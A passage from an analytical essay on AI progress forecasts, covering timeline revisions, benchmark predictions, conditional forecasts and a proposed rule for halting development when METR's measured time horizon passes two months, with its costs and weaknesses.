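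The AI Futures Project had also changed direction before November 2026. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By the spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI system meets this milestone when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made little change but added revenue and measured productivity gains to the evidence. Changing a forecast in response to new evidence is a good habit, and Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to the acceleration in benchmark trends that followed. But plans should not depend heavily on a date that can move by years in either direction within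 12 months. Mowshowitz draws much the same conclusion and wants plans that would work whether or not AI takes over research in 2027.

### Forecasts that a score can settle

In August 2025 Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) also reports a forecast of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. The best model had scored 53% by the end of 2025. Both forecasts were higher than most other people's.

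The scores were public, so Todd could work out where his forecasts had gone wrong. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise when progress is steady, since going from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he had corrected both mistakes. The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon could be checked in a similar way. In the spring, its experts predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had closed.

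A bad forecast about a threshold may never be clearly proved wrong. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concludes that leading companies are close to fully handing off the execution of AI research to AI. It cites Anthropic's estimate that AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work. Yet in October, OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of tasks lasting two hours or longer. If someone had predicted that AI would take over the execution of research by the end of 2026, both they and their critics could claim to be right.

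Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was too vague to be proved true or false until Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* supplied a more precise definition. Under that definition, the author gave the forecast about a 6% chance, though this was well before METR's report on Anthropic. Christiano's "reasonable chance" is even harder to check, because it could be right even if nothing terrible happens by May 2027.

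So far, accuracy in forecasting benchmark scores has not been a good guide to whose threshold forecasts to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lifland and Erdil could therefore agree about next year's scores and still infer threshold dates more than a decade apart.

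Mathematics is a partial exception, because a milestone there can be both important and easy to verify. In the survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry $1 million each, in about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. AI solved one in September 2026, and in November Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Levent Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another such problem. No panel had to decide whether AI was doing real mathematics. Some hacking thresholds could be just as easy to verify, but a threshold for automated research probably can't be.

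### Forecasts that join a test to an outcome

Forecasters can connect the two kinds of forecast by estimating what a test result would imply. METR tried this in a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the results. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in forecasting AI gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who have strong records on general questions, gave 8%. The estimate rose to 18%, apparently from the superforecasters' 8%, in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

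Conditional forecasts make the disagreement much easier to examine. The superforecasters more than doubled their estimate of the chance of a threefold acceleration if AI succeeded on long projects, so they evidently considered such success a real warning, but they still thought the acceleration unlikely. Someone who gave 80% in the same scenario would have to explain why a month-long project is so decisive. The condition also needs to be defined carefully, or people will argue about whether AI has met it.

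### Halting at a fixed time horizon

A rule can tie a decision to a test result without a forecast of when that result will occur. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, proposes that a developer halt when METR's 50% time horizon for its models passes two months, and that an independent body judge whether this has happened. The author chose two months because a good researcher working without AI needs about that long to write a paper that a leading conference will accept. The author concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary but defends the principle of making a concrete commitment in advance.

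OpenAI's Critical tier for self-improvement is vaguely defined and likely to take effect late, and the proposal responds to both weaknesses. The post also notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. A halt at two months would give outsiders something definite to check and would probably take effect sooner than the Critical tier.

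The limit of two working months is about 333 hours, which is 3.1 doublings from 40 hours. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon would reach the limit in about October 2027. The post expressed hope for roughly two years to prepare.

But the measurement would be very noisy. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from five to 66 hours, according to Lee, a range of 3.7 doublings. If the uncertainty were similar at two months, a rule that used the bottom of the interval would trigger about 13 months later than one that used the top. A company with billions of dollars at stake would argue for the bottom. The rule should therefore specify the top in advance, which would apply the "cannot rule out" principle and give developers a reason to pay for better measurements.

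Those measurements would be expensive. The Decoder reports that METR valued skilled work at $150 an hour in another study. At that rate, one person's attempt at a two-month task would cost $50,000, and many attempts would fail. Three attempts at each of twenty such tasks would cost $3 million, which is still trivial compared with the cost of a frontier model. Time is a bigger difficulty, because each attempt takes two months and the testers would need to have their tasks ready before the models were ready.

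It is much less clear whether two months is the right place to stop. If the 33-fold gap held, a model with a two-month horizon on METR's tasks could do about ten hours of real research work at the same success rate. Developers would reasonably say that such a model is nowhere near able to replace their staff. Yet AI with a shorter horizon may already have sped up Anthropic's research considerably. The limit could therefore be too early if the danger is AI replacing researchers, but too late if the danger is AI speeding up their work.

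A halt based on software tasks could supplement, but not replace, thresholds for other dangers, such as help with weapons. Once a company's permission to continue depended on the result, it would have a motive to test its models with weak tools, or to avoid training them on the kinds of work METR measures. Avoiding that training would do little to reduce the danger if the models improved at everything else.

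OpenAI has suggested using a different measure, perplexity, to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI published its models' perplexity after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity is easy to compute and doesn't require people to spend months on a task. However, it is an even less direct measure of harm than a time horizon, and it misses improvements from later training, which produced most of the recent leaps in ability, according to the forum post. It could help show whether companies were slowing down together, but it would be a poor basis for deciding when a particular model had become too dangerous.

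METR's expenditure horizon, the budget up to which an AI agent is better value than a person, is more relevant to automated research because a limit in dollars could be compared directly with what a company spends on experiments. But METR's figure for human costs came from interviews with two people and estimates by an AI model, and METR calls it very uncertain, so it isn't yet reliable enough to justify a halt.

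Any of these rules would also need an independent body that can test models before release, since a company can use a model in its own research long before the public sees it. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to employees', but Mother Jones notes that such access depends on company policy. A company that expected to fail the test could refuse to give testers access.
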